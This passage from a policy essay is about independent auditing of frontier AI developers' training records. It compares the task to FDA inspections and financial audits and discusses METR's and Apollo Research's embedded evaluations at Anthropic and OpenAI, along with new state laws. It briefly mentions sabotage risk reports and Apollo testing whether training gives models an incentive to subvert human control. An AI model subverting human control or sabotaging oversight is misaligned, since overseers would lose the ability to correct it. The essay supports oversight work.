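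AI also has no settled equivalent of materiality, the accounting test of whether an error is large enough to matter. The amount of computing used is a poor substitute, because agentic training can matter even when it uses little. A regulator could instead judge an undeclared job by its effect, testing the model before and after the job. Or it could follow drug law, treating any undeclared job as a violation and setting the penalty by its seriousness. Drug law's approach is easier to apply but would catch many honest mistakes.

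Developers will object that training records contain their most valuable secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the material the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason to let outside evaluators see such material privately. FDA inspectors similarly see a company's formulas and black them out of public letters. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. An evaluator could study bulk data on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data leaves the building. An evaluator can't unlearn an algorithm, so developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, as companies already do with financial auditors. Evaluators could also begin with old training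 runs, whose secrets are less valuable.

Finally, AI examiners have no history of caught falsifications to learn from. FDA investigators know to search for trial injections because earlier investigators found them. The closest equivalent in AI is what developers disclose about themselves. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, covers episodes such as training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Such disclosures are useful, but they don't show whether an outsider would have found the problem if the company had hidden it.

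Auditors could practise on deliberate tests. A developer could train a set of small models, write false declarations for 20 of them, and see how many the auditors catch. If they caught 18, the true detection rate for that kind of falsehood would probably be between 68 and 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A real falsifier might think of something the testers did not, but the tests would still provide more information about detection rates than the FDA or the PCAOB has ever had about its own.

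### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders see more of their internal records. The best-documented case involves Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further private evidence. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. It also found that the evidence in the company's report did not adequately support the conclusion, although METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. The miscount looks like an honest error, but METR found it the same way Thakur's team found Ranbaxy's false data, by examining the evidence behind a company's summary.

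In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have known that the figure was so close to 2. In its *Review of the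 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

However, most readers still can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe how much they depended on the redacted evidence. Readers of an audit opinion can't see the underlying evidence either, but they can at least rely on the PCAOB to inspect the auditor's file.

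These reports did not include a test of a training declaration. Evaluators' access could in principle allow one, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also describes evaluators observing models as they are trained and talking directly to employees. The company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

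Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR's reports suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which counts against the harshest version of this criticism. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a drug company that refuses FDA inspections may lose the right to sell its drugs. Funding is also a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a major user of its coding tool, to evaluate it. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

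OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes the agreements fall short of the promise.

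Of the OpenAI pilots, Apollo Research's comes closest to examining training records. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. For that, they would presumably need to see some of the tasks and rewards. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which has less to do with how OpenAI trained its models.

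### Laws and proposals

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor would examine training records only if the audit required checking a claim about training. For example, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the job records if a developer had promised in its published safety framework to do no agentic reinforcement learning, but might never open them if the developer had promised only to test finished models.

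California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models. Its protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53. An engineer who knew the truth about job 6203 might not have that role, and a false label on an office assistant's training might not count as a catastrophic danger. A tools-only law would therefore need its own protection for anyone who reports a false declaration. It might also need rewards, since Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed.

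The training-run assessments proposed by Apollo Research would examine training records in the most depth. Evaluators would examine fine-tuning data, the environments and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts. They would also review a log of the developer's decisions, including each time it saw a problem and changed the training in response. Because this work can happen during training, it need not delay a release. Apollo doubts that regulation will make such assessments compulsory in time, so it suggests starting with voluntary pilots. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to finish its own proposal by 15 December 2026, covering how governments could help evaluators get funding and access while staying independent.
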